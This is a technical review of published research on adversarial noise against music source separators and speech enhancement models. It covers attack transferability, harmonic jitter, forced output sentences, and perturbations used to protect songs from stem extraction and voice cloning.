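The 14.13 dB fall in Demucs's SIR is consistent with their description, since a hiss unrelated to the instruments would hardly affect SIR. But the fall could come from either suppression or leakage, because SIR drops by 20 dB whether the accompaniment in the vocal track becomes ten times stronger in amplitude or the singing becomes ten times weaker. Turning the target down, even to silence, can't lower the SDR below 0 dB, so the score of about −0.8 dB for "other" suggests that the attack also added sound to that stem. Takahashi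 and colleagues don't report a separate measure of artefacts, so the claim that there was no foreign noise relies on their own observation.

This kind of damage is expected in models with an explicit mask, because a wrong weight either removes the target or lets something else through. However, Takahashi and colleagues observed the same tendency in Demucs and in MDenseNet, a spectrogram model they ran without Wiener filtering, even though both estimate the target directly. They hypothesise that such models learn to mask internally and that the adversarial noise corrupts this hidden mask.

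Défossez and colleagues remark that Demucs could represent masks because of how it is built. Each of its six compressing blocks ends in a gated linear unit, which splits its channels in half and multiplies one half by weights between 0 and 1 computed from the other half. Skip connections then carry the gated signal to the output side of the network. The design alone doesn't establish that training produces masks.

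The missing hiss has simpler explanations. The model was trained only on songs and their stems, which gave it many examples of routing instruments to tracks and none of generating unrelated noise. The accompaniment also already has high energy in the input, so an attack can add a large squared error by changing where the model sends it. That may take much less noise than making the model create a new sound of the same strength.

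In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, the squared-error attacks often caused something like the leakage in music, while the attacks on intelligibility turned the speech into gibberish. The type of damage therefore depends partly on the attack's objective, which is another reason for caution because the 2020 study used only squared error.

### How to test for a hidden mask

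Comparing Demucs's output with the mixture on ordinary songs wouldn't show whether the model works by masking. A good vocal estimate is part of the mixture, so it looks like a masked mixture however the model produced it.

A more informative test would try to make the model produce a sound that isn't in the recording. A tester could remove everything between 2,000 and 3,000 Hz from a song, then search for noise, also outside that band, that makes Demucs output a 2,500 Hz tone. A mask on an ordinary spectrogram can't do this, because multiplying an empty cell by any weight leaves it empty. If the attack succeeded, Demucs could not be working as a mask of this kind. If it failed, that would give some support to the hypothesis that Demucs does work this way, although the optimiser might have missed a solution.

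This test could miss a hidden mask in Demucs, because the mask would apply to a learned representation whose channels may each cover a wide range of frequencies, and gating such a channel could produce sound in the empty band. Conv-TasNet, which has an explicit mask over a learned representation, would be a useful comparison. If both models produced the tone equally easily, the result would be weak evidence about whether Demucs has a hidden mask.

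The gates also allow a more direct test:

1. Run Demucs on the clean song and on the attacked song, and store the gate weights from both runs.
2. Run it on the clean song again, replacing the gate weights with those from the attacked run.
3. Run it on the attacked song with the gate weights from the clean run.

If the noise works by corrupting a mask, the second step should reproduce most of the damage and the third should remove most of it. If swapping the gates has little effect, the damage must come from elsewhere, such as the LSTM or the signal passing through the gates. Searches found no published test of this kind on a music separator.

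### Noise computed on another model

Takahashi and colleagues tested transfer by applying the noise they had computed for Open-Unmix and Demucs to other models. These included the music version of Conv-TasNet and the second Demucs, which was trained with 150 extra songs.

| Noise computed on | Tested on | Access | SDR loss | Growth in error energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Demucs | White-box | 5.83 dB | 283% |
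| Open-Unmix | Open-Unmix | White-box | 2.66 dB | 85% |
| Demucs | Demucs with extra songs | Gray-box | 1.20 dB | 32% |
| Demucs | Conv-TasNet | Black-box | 0.52 dB | 13% |
| Open-Unmix | Demucs | Black-box | 0.33 dB | 8% |
| Demucs | Open-Unmix | Black-box | 0.19 dB | 4% |

The noise loses most of its effect on other models. Even in a model with the same architecture, it added only about a ninth as much error energy, relative to the error on clean audio, as it did in the Demucs model it was made for.

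The second version of Demucs lost 7 dB on its vocal score when *Amicable examples for informed source separation* computed louder noise directly on that model, so it isn't simply harder to attack. The 2020 noise had less effect because it was computed from another model's gradients.

Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Conv-TasNet lost more than Open-Unmix because it is more like Demucs, since both use convolutions and work on the waveform. That is plausible, but they didn't run a white-box attack on Conv-TasNet, so it might just be more sensitive to noise in general. Similarity alone can't explain why Demucs lost more from noise made for Open-Unmix than Open-Unmix lost from noise made for Demucs, because the two models are equally dissimilar in both directions.

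Takahashi and colleagues also didn't measure the effect of random noise at 37 dB as a control, and such noise might lower the SDR slightly by itself. The low DSA doesn't rule this out, because it is calculated as if the separation stayed the same. Very little of the 0.19 dB loss may therefore be due to transfer.

### A later test with helpful noise

Searches of preprints and the web turned up only one later comparison across several music separators, and it uses noise that improves the separation. *Amicable examples for informed source separation* computed this noise on UMX-HQ, a version of Open-Unmix trained on the uncompressed songs, and tested it on three other models.

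| Tested on | Relation to UMX-HQ | Gain for vocals | Mean gain over four stems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMX-HQ | The same model | 2.19 dB | 1.97 dB |
| UMX | Same architecture, nearly the same training data | 0.88 dB | 0.90 dB |
| D3Net | Different architecture, also uses the spectrogram | 0.10 dB | 0.03 dB |
| Demucs | Different architecture, uses the waveform | −0.05 dB | 0.07 dB |

The two versions of Open-Unmix were trained on the same songs, but according to PyTorch, compression had removed everything above 16 kHz from the recordings used for UMX, while those used for UMX-HQ had the full bandwidth. Nearly half of the gain carried over between them, compared with about a fifth of the loss in decibels between the two versions of Demucs, whose training data differed more. Similar training data may therefore matter as well as architecture, although the studies used different models and different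 kinds of noise. If so, it would be harder to attack a private model trained on a company's own catalogue, even if the architecture is public.

The helpful noise barely affected D3Net, even though D3Net works on the spectrogram, as UMX-HQ does. This also suggests that two models both working on the spectrogram isn't enough for noise to transfer between them.

Harmful noise might transfer more easily than helpful noise, because helpful noise has to move the output towards the true sources, while any large movement away from them does harm. The results for Demucs are compatible with this. Harmful noise from Open-Unmix reduced its performance by 0.33 dB at 37 dB, while the helpful noise changed its vocals by only 0.05 dB.

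### How robust are separators to black-box attacks?

Takahashi and colleagues' results support the claim that noise computed on one separator by plain gradient descent, at about 37 dB, does little harm to a different one. This is narrower than their conclusion that the separators are robust to black-box attack.

Optimising noise for 300 steps on one model can fit it to peculiarities that no other model shares. Attackers of image classifiers use several methods to avoid this and make the noise more likely to transfer. Takahashi and colleagues cite two of them, but the 2020 attack used neither. One adds momentum, so that each step follows an accumulated average of past gradients rather than just the latest one. The other uses the skip connections in the model on which the attacker computes the noise. An attacker can also compute the noise on several separators at once, in the hope that noise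 that works on all of them will work on another. *Amicable examples for informed source separation* computed noise on two separators together but tested it only on those two. Searches found no test of whether noise made with any of these methods transfers to a different music separator.

The noise was also quieter than it had to be. In the listening test, people were close to guessing at 30.33 dB, where the noise has 4.7 times the energy. If the change in the output grows in proportion to the noise and is uncorrelated with the model's existing error, the three black-box losses of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52 dB would rise to about 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0 dB at that level, and the gray-box loss would rise from 1.2 to 4.0 dB. These estimates are probably too high, because the same calculation predicts a white-box loss of 7.0 dB for Open-Unmix at 30.33 dB, and the study found 5.23 dB, assuming that test used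 Open-Unmix. Even so, the gray-box case looks much less safe at the louder level.

Three black-box pairs give little indication of how widely results could vary. Transfer varied widely even among the small digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues. Current separators may also resemble each other more than Open-Unmix and Demucs did, since many developers now start from the same published BS-RoFormer weights. Noise computed on those weights might carry over well to models fine-tuned from them. Evidence from speech gives some reason to doubt this, because simple transfer failed there even between differently trained versions of Demucs.

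An online separation service returns $f(x)$ for any song a user uploads, so an attacker could also collect many outputs, train a model to imitate the service, and compute the noise on that model. This takes more effort than downloading Demucs but doesn't require access to the service's parameters or training songs. The 2020 experiments don't cover this attack.

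## Attacks on speech separation and speech enhancement

Speech separators often feed a speech recogniser, so an attacker may care more about the transcript than about how the separated voices sound. In *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Separation Systems*, Trinh, Moh and Moh (2022) attacked a system in which Conv-TasNet split a recording of two people talking at once and a recogniser transcribed each voice. The added noise was meant to make the two transcripts similar, even though the separated voices still sounded clearly different.

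| Measure | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, Wav2Vec2 | 4.22% | 64.07% |
| Word error rate, Speech2Text | 10% | 84.55% |
| Character error rate against the attacker's transcript | 113% | 24.77% |

The separation itself got worse by only 0.34 dB.

SDR barely changes under this attack because it measures the energy of the error, not its effect on the next program. A loss of 0.34 dB means the error energy grew by 8%. If Conv-TasNet separates the voices at 15 dB, a typical score for such mixtures, the error rises from 3.2% of the voice's energy to 3.4%. The extra error is then about 26 dB below the voice. That can be enough to mislead a recogniser, which is a neural network with its own weaknesses. Qin and colleagues changed a recogniser's entire transcript with noise that people seldom noticed.

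The attack is therefore little evidence of whether Conv-TasNet is fragile. A separator that works properly still lets some added noise through, and an attacker who computes gradients through both networks can shape that part to mislead the recogniser. DSA, the loss expected from merely adding the noise to the clean output, would help determine whether the separator is at fault. If it also came to about 0.34 dB, the separator would have done nothing worse than pass the noise on. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* points out that it also remains unclear how audible the noise has to be.

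### Shifting the harmonics

Conv-TasNet can also fail at the separation itself, and causing this failure doesn't take a gradient. A voiced sound, such as a vowel, consists of a fundamental frequency $f_0$ and harmonics at whole multiples of it. Parikh, Kavalerov and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonicity Plays a Critical Role*, resynthesised speech with each harmonic slightly out of place:

$$f_n=n f_0+J_n f_0,\qquad -J\le J_n\le J .$$

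The offsets $J_n$ are random. With $J=0.03$ and a fundamental of 120 Hz, no harmonic moves by more than 3.6 Hz, so the tenth harmonic stays between 1,196.4 and 1,203.6 Hz.

At this setting, Conv-TasNet's SDR improvement fell from 15.4 dB to 0.70 dB. SDR improvement is the SDR of the separated voice minus the SDR of the unprocessed mixture, so the model was barely separating the voices. DPT-Net, a separator built on Transformers, fell from 20.2 dB to 0.7 dB. The results section gives these figures for mixtures where both voices were jittered, although the abstract attributes the drop to jitter in one voice. SDR improvement fell less for mixtures with one natural voice.

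Experiments with artificial tones suggest a reason. In one, a sound with components at 200 and 600 Hz partly overlapped another with components at 100, 300 and 500 Hz. During the overlap, Conv-TasNet grouped the components as if they were the harmonics of a single 100 Hz tone. The model seems to separate voices largely by detecting complete harmonic series, which jitter destroys.

Parikh and colleagues call the 3% jitter imperceptible but report no listening test. They cite earlier experiments in which people also found inharmonic voices harder to separate, though only modestly.

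Unlike the quiet noise of the music attacks, jitter can produce a perturbation with more energy than the speech itself, even though the original and jittered versions may sound nearly the same. A component shifted by 2 Hz is half a cycle out of step after a quarter of a second. Once most components have drifted like this, subtracting the original speech from the jittered version leaves a signal with about twice the energy of the original, a DI of about −3 dB. The attacker also needs each voice separately, before the voices are mixed, so someone who has only the finished recording cannot use this attack.

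Training on jittered speech didn't solve the problem. A Conv-TasNet trained only on voices with 30% jitter reached 10.6 dB on similar voices but did poorly on natural speech. Training on both kinds restored performance on natural speech, but jittered mixtures remained difficult. Parikh and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible inharmonic patterns for the training data to cover.

Ordinary filtering also greatly degrades separation. *An Empirical Analysis on the Vulnerabilities of End-to-End Speech Segregation Models* (Parikh, Rochette and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing the band from 350 to 400 Hz from speech mixtures lowered Conv-TasNet's score from above 15 dB to 6.8 dB. Removing 650 to 700 Hz lowered it to 9.6 dB.

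They then replaced Conv-TasNet's learned encoder with a spectrogram and retrained the same separation network. The new version correctly separated tones with missing harmonics that the original had failed to separate. This is a closer comparison than Demucs against Open-Unmix because most of the network stayed the same, and it somewhat supports the idea that a learned waveform encoder is a weak point. But the training objective also changed, and the evidence for the spectrogram version comes from example tones, not scores on speech. The harmonicity study had also said, without giving numbers, that spectrogram models share the weakness.

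Two-speaker separators have another possible weak point, because they must assign each voice to an output. In 86% of the test mixtures, Conv-TasNet sent the lower-pitched voice to its first output. A short silence that muted the lower of two alternating tones could make it assign the sound near the gap to the wrong output. An attacker might exploit this by making the speakers swap outputs halfway through a sentence, though none of these studies tried it. SDR would fall sharply, although every word would remain audible in one output or the other.

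### Early attacks on speech enhancement

*Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement* (2022) presents what its authors believed was the first adversarial attack on speech enhancers. The journal version is Dong, Yan and Wang (2023), *Adversarial Examples Protect Your Privacy on Speech Enhancement System*. They attacked two enhancers, SEGAN and MetricGAN+, on noisy recordings with signal-to-noise ratios from −8 to 8 dB, usually trying to make the output silent. The word error rate between a recogniser's transcripts of the enhanced speech with and without the attack reached 89.0%. When they instead tried to make the enhancer output a different sentence, the word error rate against that sentence was as low as 33.75%.

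In Dong and colleagues' results, adversarial noise transferred better from SEGAN to MetricGAN+ than in the other direction, though they describe transfer between the two enhancers as weak. Noise computed on SEGAN raised the word error rate by 53 percentage points on SEGAN and 42 on MetricGAN+. Noise computed on MetricGAN+ raised it by 58 points on MetricGAN+ and only 20 on SEGAN. According to the denoising study, their noise is audible, so these results don't show that inaudible noise would transfer equally well.

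### Turning speech into gibberish

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (ICLR 2026) attacked four open-source denoisers with noise kept below lowered masking thresholds. It attacked 20 utterances for each combination of model, background noise level, and presence or absence of room echo. The clips lasted ten seconds, except those for MP-SENet, which were limited to five because the model needed so much memory.

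The objective was to lower STOI, which measures intelligibility, and every attack ran for 5,000 steps. The table gives the STOI of the output minus that of the input, averaged over 20 utterances with room echo and background noise 30 dB below the speech.

| Model | Works on | Parameters | Change without attack | Change with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-SubNet+ | Spectrogram | 8.7 million | +0.035 | −0.338 |
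| FRCRN | Spectrogram | 10.3 million | +0.057 | −1.034 |
| Demucs (speech version) | Waveform | 33.5 million | +0.031 | −1.082 |
| MP-SENet | Spectrogram | 2.3 million | +0.036 | −1.258 |

Since STOI can't exceed 1, a fall of more than 1 means the output's STOI was below zero. An output unrelated to the speech would score around zero, but the attacks on the last three models produced sound that tended to get louder where the speech got quieter. The order of these three probably has little practical meaning, because the words are lost well before STOI reaches zero.

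Full-SubNet+ did better, although the attack often reduced its output to gibberish too. The researchers attribute its advantage to unstable gradients, which make effective perturbations harder to find, rather than to real tolerance of the noise.

Neither the number of parameters nor the type of input explains the ranking. Demucs falls between two spectrogram models here, whereas in the music study it lost more than twice as many decibels as Open-Unmix. One possible reason is that receiving only magnitudes protected Open-Unmix, while all three spectrogram denoisers also process phase.

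The attacks worked even when the recordings had no echo and the background noise was 70 dB below the speech, or about 0.03% of its amplitude. A denoiser could process such a recording almost perfectly by returning it unchanged, so the attacks don't depend on the original recording being difficult to denoise. The background is also too quiet to mask the adversarial noise, so the speech has to mask it.

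### What people could understand

STOI was the attack's objective, so a low STOI alone is weak evidence of success. In the denoising study, 15 audio and multimedia researchers were therefore also asked to transcribe 18 five-second clips. Six were attacked recordings that had not been denoised, six were denoised recordings with no attack, and six were attacked recordings after denoising. The clips covered Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet, with room echo and background noise 30 or 50 dB below the speech.

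Word accuracy was close to zero for the denoised attacked recordings and reasonably good for the other two groups. Based on the confidence bounds, the gap was at least 46 percentage points in both cases. Since people could understand the attacked recordings before denoising, the denoiser must have made the words unintelligible.

In the ABX test described earlier, the same listeners correctly distinguished the attacked recordings from the originals only 59% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers used their tightest masking limit for these attacks, which makes the transcription result more impressive.

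The transcription test is small, with only two denoised attacked clips per model. The three groups also used different sentences, which could account for some of the difference between them. But the choice of sentences is very unlikely to explain a fall to nearly zero. The researchers had selected clips with common words and left out one recording of almost unintelligible whispering.

### Where these attacks failed

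The noise did not work against other architectures. This table gives the change in STOI for every pairing, averaged over the attacks in the main experiments.

| Noise computed on | Demucs | Full-SubNet+ | FRCRN | MP-SENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Full-SubNet+ | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| FRCRN | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.99 | 0.08 |
| MP-SENet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −1.25 |

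Every figure off the diagonal is positive, which means the denoiser still made the speech slightly more intelligible.

The researchers also computed noise jointly on two versions of Demucs and tested it on a third. To help the attack, they raised the masking thresholds back to their original level. The noise slightly lowered the quality of the speech, more so in noisy or echoing recordings, but people could still have understood the speech. This suggests that the same method may not work well on music separators. However, the researchers computed the noise on only two models and didn't use the more elaborate transfer methods developed for other audio models.

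A universal perturbation is a single piece of added noise that works for many utterances, which would let an attacker disrupt live speech without knowing the words in advance. The denoising study tested this attack under favourable conditions, with the same background noise and room for every utterance. To be inaudible in all of them, the perturbation had to stay below the lowest masking threshold of any utterance at each moment and frequency. Where one utterance has a pause, speech in another can't mask the perturbation, so in effect only the shared background noise can. The resulting perturbation did only slight damage.

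An attacker therefore needs to know the speech beforehand or delay it long enough to compute the noise. The researchers warn that emergency services and air traffic control use many standard phrases, so an attacker might prepare noise for a few of them. This is plausible for recorded announcements but less convincing for live speech, because people never say a phrase with exactly the same timing and pitch twice, and the study didn't test whether noise made for one utterance works on another.

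An attacker who can tamper with a speech enhancer's training can also plant a hidden fault in the model. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) planted faults that ordinary clean speech triggers, so the attacker doesn't have to add any noise when someone uses the model.

The attempts to make denoisers output a chosen sentence also failed, although the scores suggested otherwise. The objective rewarded similarity to the attacker's sentence and penalised similarity to the original:

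$$\mathrm{STOI}(f(x+\delta),y')-\mathrm{STOI}(f(x+\delta),y),$$

where $y'$ is a recording of the attacker's sentence. With other recordings of the same speaker as targets, some outputs had a STOI above 0.5 against the target. Yet listeners could make out "at most a faint robotic hint" of it. Targets from other speakers or from voice-cloning software worked even less well.

STOI compares only loudness patterns, so optimising for it produced outputs that matched the target's pattern without sounding like words. A fairly high STOI reached this way was therefore not evidence that the attack had inserted new words, although a very low STOI reliably showed that the original words were gone.

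### Noise played in a room

The attacks described so far add the noise directly to the digital recording. If a loudspeaker plays the noise instead, the room's echoes change it before it reaches the microphone. The denoising study simulated this by applying a room's echo pattern to the speech, the background and the adversarial noise together, and it took that pattern into account when computing the noise. The attack still worked on every model except Full-SubNet+, but it needed a masking limit about 6 dB looser, which left a slight crackle.

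With echo patterns recorded in real rooms, the attacks still lowered STOI by more than 0.4 when the background noise was at most 30 dB below the speech. Their effect depended more on the background noise than it did in the other simulations.

These results show that echo alone doesn't stop an attack, but they don't show that one would work in a real room. The attacker knew the exact echo pattern, and the simulation used the same pattern for all three sounds, as if the speaker and the loudspeaker were in the same place. Real equipment can also distort the sound, adjust its volume automatically or compress it, and any of these might weaken the noise.

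### Imposing a chosen sentence

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* reports more success in making an enhancer output a chosen sentence, using much louder noise. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann took 100 pairs of recordings from a test set with six speakers, matching noisy speech with a clean recording of a different sentence. The attack searched for noise that would make the enhancer turn the noisy speech into the clean recording, minimising the squared difference between the spectrograms of the enhancer's output and the clean recording.

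The study trained two conventional enhancers with the same underlying network. One generates the clean spectrogram directly, and the other estimates a complex mask and multiplies the input by it. The table gives results for the direct version. The first row has no restriction on the noise, while the others use headroom scaling with a tolerance of 20 dB and progressively tighter energy limits. POLQA here measures how close the enhanced output sounds to the attacker's recording, and higher values mean closer.

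| Energy limit | Mixture-to-noise ratio | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence | POLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.9 dB | 0.02 | 4.09 |
| 15 | 5.6 dB | 0.17 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 12.9 dB | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 21.2 dB | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 32.5 dB | 1.17 | 1.09 |

Without restrictions, the attacker gets almost every word right, but the noise is louder than the recording. With the noise 12.9 dB below the recording, the attacker still makes only 20 errors per 100 words. Accuracy drops quickly as the noise gets quieter, and at 32.5 dB below the recording the attack fails completely.

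The error rates are averages over transcripts from five versions of Whisper, a speech recogniser. They vary widely, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 1.02 at 12.9 dB. One pair with an error rate of about 10 and 99 pairs with 0.1 would give roughly these values, so the attack may work better on a typical recording than the mean suggests. However, the low POLQA ratings indicate that the imposed sentence sounded much worse than the recording the attacker wanted, even though a recogniser could transcribe it.

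The mask offered little protection. With the same restrictions and almost identical noise levels, the masking enhancer had a word error rate of 0.23 instead of 0.20, and a POLQA rating of 1.57 instead of 1.81. A mask can produce a different sentence by reweighting sound that is already in the recording. These recordings had a lot of background noise, with signal-to-noise ratios from −2.5 to 17.5 dB, and the adversarial noise added more. This mask could also amplify a spectrogram cell by up to 2.8 times.

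Takahashi and colleagues suspected that Demucs uses a hidden mask, partly because they heard suppression and leakage but no foreign noise. Here, however, a model with an explicit mask produced a foreign sentence when the attacker optimized for one, and the direct enhancer behaved almost the same way. The kind of damage therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a model uses a mask.

The two studies of attacks that try to impose a chosen sentence disagree less than they appear to. Makarov and colleagues' headroom scaling let the noise grow to about 20 dB above the masking threshold, whereas the denoising study kept it 12 dB below. The objectives also differed, and minimizing squared error on the spectrogram is a much stricter goal than matching a loudness pattern. Neither study shows that an attacker can impose an intelligible sentence with noise that people can't hear.

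### Spoiling a separation takes less noise

Noise 37 dB below the music was enough to ruin the vocal track extracted by Demucs. To impose a chosen sentence on the output fairly reliably, the noise had to be about 13 dB below the speech, which is 16 times the amplitude relative to the recording.

Part of the difference comes from the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants to cause damage can use whichever direction of noise the model amplifies most. Imposing a sentence requires a particular change to the output, and the model may amplify the noise needed for it much less. As a rough example, suppose the original and imposed sentences each have energy 1, and background noise brings the recording's energy to 1.2. Replacing one sentence with the other changes the output by an energy of 2. The attacker's noise, 12.9 dB below the recording, has an energy of 0.06, so the change has about 30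 times the energy of that noise. In the earlier Demucs example, the error grew by about 890 times the energy of the noise.

However, the two noise levels aren't strictly comparable. The models and recordings differ, and dense music contains more sound to redirect than a single voice does. The 37 dB figure is a median over one-second windows, while the speech study computed one ratio for each whole recording. The measures of success also differ, and a loss of 5.83 dB in SDR can't be converted into word errors. At 32.5 dB, the attack on speech failed to impose the attacker's sentence, but the study didn't measure how much of the original sentence survived, so the quieter noise may still have spoiled the enhancement.

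A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same enhancer and recordings at several noise levels. For each level, it would report how many of the original words a recogniser still transcribes correctly and how many of the attacker's words appear in its transcript.

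## Using perturbations to protect recordings

A musician who wants to stop strangers from extracting a song's vocals only has to spoil the separation, which takes less noise than making the model produce a chosen output. Protecting a real release is still harder than demonstrating an attack. In a demonstration, the tester picks a model, computes noise for it and runs the same model on the resulting file without further changes. Once a musician releases a song, other people choose the model and may alter the file before running it, possibly years later.

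### What protection has to withstand

The musician doesn't know which separator people will use. Someone who wants the vocals can try several and keep the best result, so the noise protects the recording only as much as it degrades the least affected separator. If the noise lowers the output quality of one separator by 6 dB and that of an equally good one by 0.2 dB, anyone who tries both can get a result only 0.2 dB worse. In the 2020 study, noise computed on one separator lowered the output quality of separators of a different design by only about half a decibel at most.

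The noise in a recording also stays the same after release, so a person who fails to separate it today can keep the file and try a newer separator later. For example, noise computed on the 2019 version of Demucs may have to work against BS-RoFormer in 2026, and no one appears to have tested whether it would.

A streaming service may compress the song before it reaches a separator, and users may cut it, speed it up or change its tone. The only evidence on how such changes affect perturbations in source separation is for MP3 compression, and it comes from noise designed to help the separator.

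The evidence on audibility is more favorable, since listeners did little better than guessing at detecting the noise at a DI of about 30 dB. But the listening test in the 2020 study was too small to rule out that people hear the noise in one play out of ten. A popular song gets millions of plays, and some artists would not accept noise that is audible that often.

Musicians have some advantages over other attackers. They own the separate tracks, so they can maximise the true separation error instead of the distance from the model's output. They can also add noise to the vocal track before mixing and let the computation run overnight.

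### Noise that helps the separator

In *Amicable examples for informed source separation*, Takahashi and Mitsufuji reversed the sign of the attack's main term. They minimise

$$L(\nu)=\|f(x+\nu)-y\|^2+\lambda\,C_{\mathrm{STPR}}(\nu),$$

where $y$ stands for the true sources and $\nu$ is what they call amicable noise. The penalty is the same STPR that hid the harmful noise.

Amicable noise was meant for informed source separation, in which a producer who has the separate tracks sends information that helps someone separate the mix later. Earlier methods needed a separator built to use this information. Amicable noise puts it in the recording itself, where it helps an ordinary, unmodified pretrained separator.

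Noise that improves separation could have been much harder to find than noise that worsens it, because it has to push the output towards one particular target rather than in any direction, and the optimiser may get stuck on the way. Takahashi and Mitsufuji also found that they needed the penalty on the noise to get reliable improvements, even though the main term of the objective already discourages too much noise because it makes the separation worse.

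The method worked well on Open-Unmix HQ, the version trained on uncompressed songs.

| Stem | SDR, original song | SDR, with amicable noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocals | 6.25 dB | 8.44 dB | 2.19 dB |
| Drums | 6.24 dB | 8.03 dB | 1.79 dB |
| Bass | 5.07 dB | 6.76 dB | 1.69 dB |
| Other | 3.40 dB | 5.61 dB | 2.21 dB |
| Mean | 5.24 dB | 7.21 dB | 1.97 dB |

The published scores support a gain of only 1.97 dB, which corresponds to removing about 36% of the error energy. The average improvement given in the abstract is 2.23 dB, and Takahashi and Mitsufuji don't explain the difference. The higher figure may come from louder noise. They measured the gain at several noise levels and report "more than 2 dB" at a DI of 27.8 dB, but they don't give the DI for the scores in the table.

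Demucs and D3Net gained less than 0.1 dB on average from the same noise.

Takahashi and Mitsufuji then compressed the songs as MP3 files. At 256 kbps, the gain was nearly unchanged. At 128 kbps, 1.57 dB of the gain remained, which is 80% of 1.97 dB or 70% of 2.23 dB. This is good evidence that noise can survive ordinary compression, but the evidence covers only noise that helps separation.

Harmful noise might survive MP3 compression less well than amicable noise because it can be much quieter. The noise that ruined Demucs's vocals had a DI of 37 dB, so it had roughly a third of the amplitude of the amicable noise in the listening test. An MP3 encoder introduces errors that depend mainly on the music, and errors of a given size disturb quiet noise more than loud noise. But harmful noise may tolerate more distortion because it doesn't have to reach a precise target. A simple test would be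 to compress the perturbed and clean songs at the same bit rate and separate both. The clean song is needed as a control because compression may itself lower the SDR.

Noise that survives MP3 compression may not survive editing. Speeding a song up by 2% moves a 1,000 Hz component to 1,020 Hz and changes the timing of everything the separator receives.

### One perturbation for several models

Takahashi and Mitsufuji extended their objective to several separators at once:

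$$L(\nu)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\|f_i(x+\nu)-y\|^2+\lambda\,C_{\mathrm{STPR}}(\nu).$$

Each separator $f_i$ has a weight $\alpha_i$. Minimising the loss reduces the error of a separator with a positive weight and increases the error of one with a negative weight. This was tried with Open-Unmix HQ and the version of Demucs trained on 150 extra songs. Demucs's weight was 100 times as large as Open-Unmix's, to balance the different sizes of the two errors.

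| Aim | Weights | DI | Open-Unmix HQ, mean change | Demucs, mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both | 1 and 100 | 29.21 dB | +1.63 dB | +2.09 dB |
| Help Open-Unmix, harm Demucs | 1 and −100 | 28.82 dB | +1.62 dB | −6.21 dB |

In the second case, Demucs's mean SDR fell from 6.56 to 0.35 dB, close to the 0 dB that silent stems would score.

Open-Unmix's result was only 0.01 dB worse when the noise harmed Demucs instead of helping it. This suggests that the two models respond to largely separate components of the noise. In the linear approximation used earlier, the noise would be a sum $\nu_1+\nu_2$, where Open-Unmix amplifies $\nu_1$ and barely responds to $\nu_2$, and Demucs does the opposite. The optimiser can then adjust each part almost independently. That would also explain why noise computed on one of these models has so little effect on the other. This poor transfer allows selective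 protection, although it makes general protection difficult.

A record company could use this to sell access to a song's stems. Suppose it licenses a karaoke app built on one separator and wants the free alternatives to fail. It can release a single file that the app separates better than the original recording but that the targeted alternatives separate badly. The app needs no key or special decoder.

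However, the noise is optimized only against the separators in the sum, so it protects against others only if its effect happens to transfer to them. The company needs a separator's gradients to include it in the sum, which rules out models that don't exist yet and most closed commercial software.

The licensed separator also has to stay private, because anyone who runs it benefits from the noise. Open-Unmix HQ is publicly available, and it extracted vocals from the perturbed songs at 7.89 dB, compared with 7.50 dB for Demucs on the unperturbed songs. Someone with both programs would therefore have got better vocals from the "protected" songs. If the company keeps its separator private but later retrains it, the benefit may shrink, since even the other version of Open-Unmix kept less than half of the average gain.

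The published experiment included only two separators, but a rough calculation suggests how many one perturbation might cover. If each separator needs its own noise at a DI of 37 dB and these noises are uncorrelated, their energies add. Ten would have a combined DI of 27 dB, slightly louder than the amicable noise that audio engineers couldn't pick out at 27.8 dB. Fifty would have a DI of 20 dB, which people would be much more likely to hear. The calculation assumes that every separator is as sensitive as Demucs and that the noise for one doesn't undo the noise for another.

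### Protecting a singer's voice from cloning

Some musicians worry less about extracted vocals than about what people do with them. One use is singing voice conversion, which takes the words and melody from one recording and another singer's voice from other recordings, and produces the song as if that singer had performed it. Weng, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *VocalRep* that the vocals for these systems typically come from running a separator on a finished mix. Protective noise in a released song therefore usually has to pass through a separator before it can affect the conversion.

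*SongBsAb* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks the conversion itself. A typical conversion system has one network that extracts the singer's identity, another that extracts the lyrics, and a third component for pitch. A decoder combines their outputs. The owner of a song can't know whether someone will use it for its words or for its singer's voice, so SongBsAb computes noise against both uses.

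To disguise the singer, the noise moves the identity features away from the original voice and towards the opposite-gender singer whose voice is least similar. To disrupt the words, it moves the lyric features towards those of ten recordings with other lyrics. A masking penalty keeps the noise quiet. In each spectrogram cell, the penalty uses the higher of two thresholds, one from the voice and one from the backing track, so loud instruments allow more noise. The search took 1,000 steps and just under five minutes per recording on one graphics card.

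SongBsAb reduced the rate of successful conversions by 97.3% to 99.4% in tests on Chinese and English singing with four conversion systems. A conversion counted as successful only if it resembled the chosen singer and preserved the lyrics. AntiFake, an earlier method for protecting speech, reduced the rate by 68.0% to 79.1%, mostly by disguising the singer, and had little effect on the lyrics.

Chen and colleagues also asked 120 people in China whether pairs of recordings had the same singer. With protection, 97% of answers comparing the cloned voice with the real one were "different", 58 percentage points more than without it. The figure was still 91% when the noise came from identity networks other than the one in the conversion system.

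The noise therefore transfers much better between these networks than between music separators. This may be partly because an identity network reduces a whole recording to one list of features, so pushing those features towards another singer's is more like fooling a classifier than ruining a separation. The noise was also louder, at around 26 to 32 dB below the song in most of the main tests.

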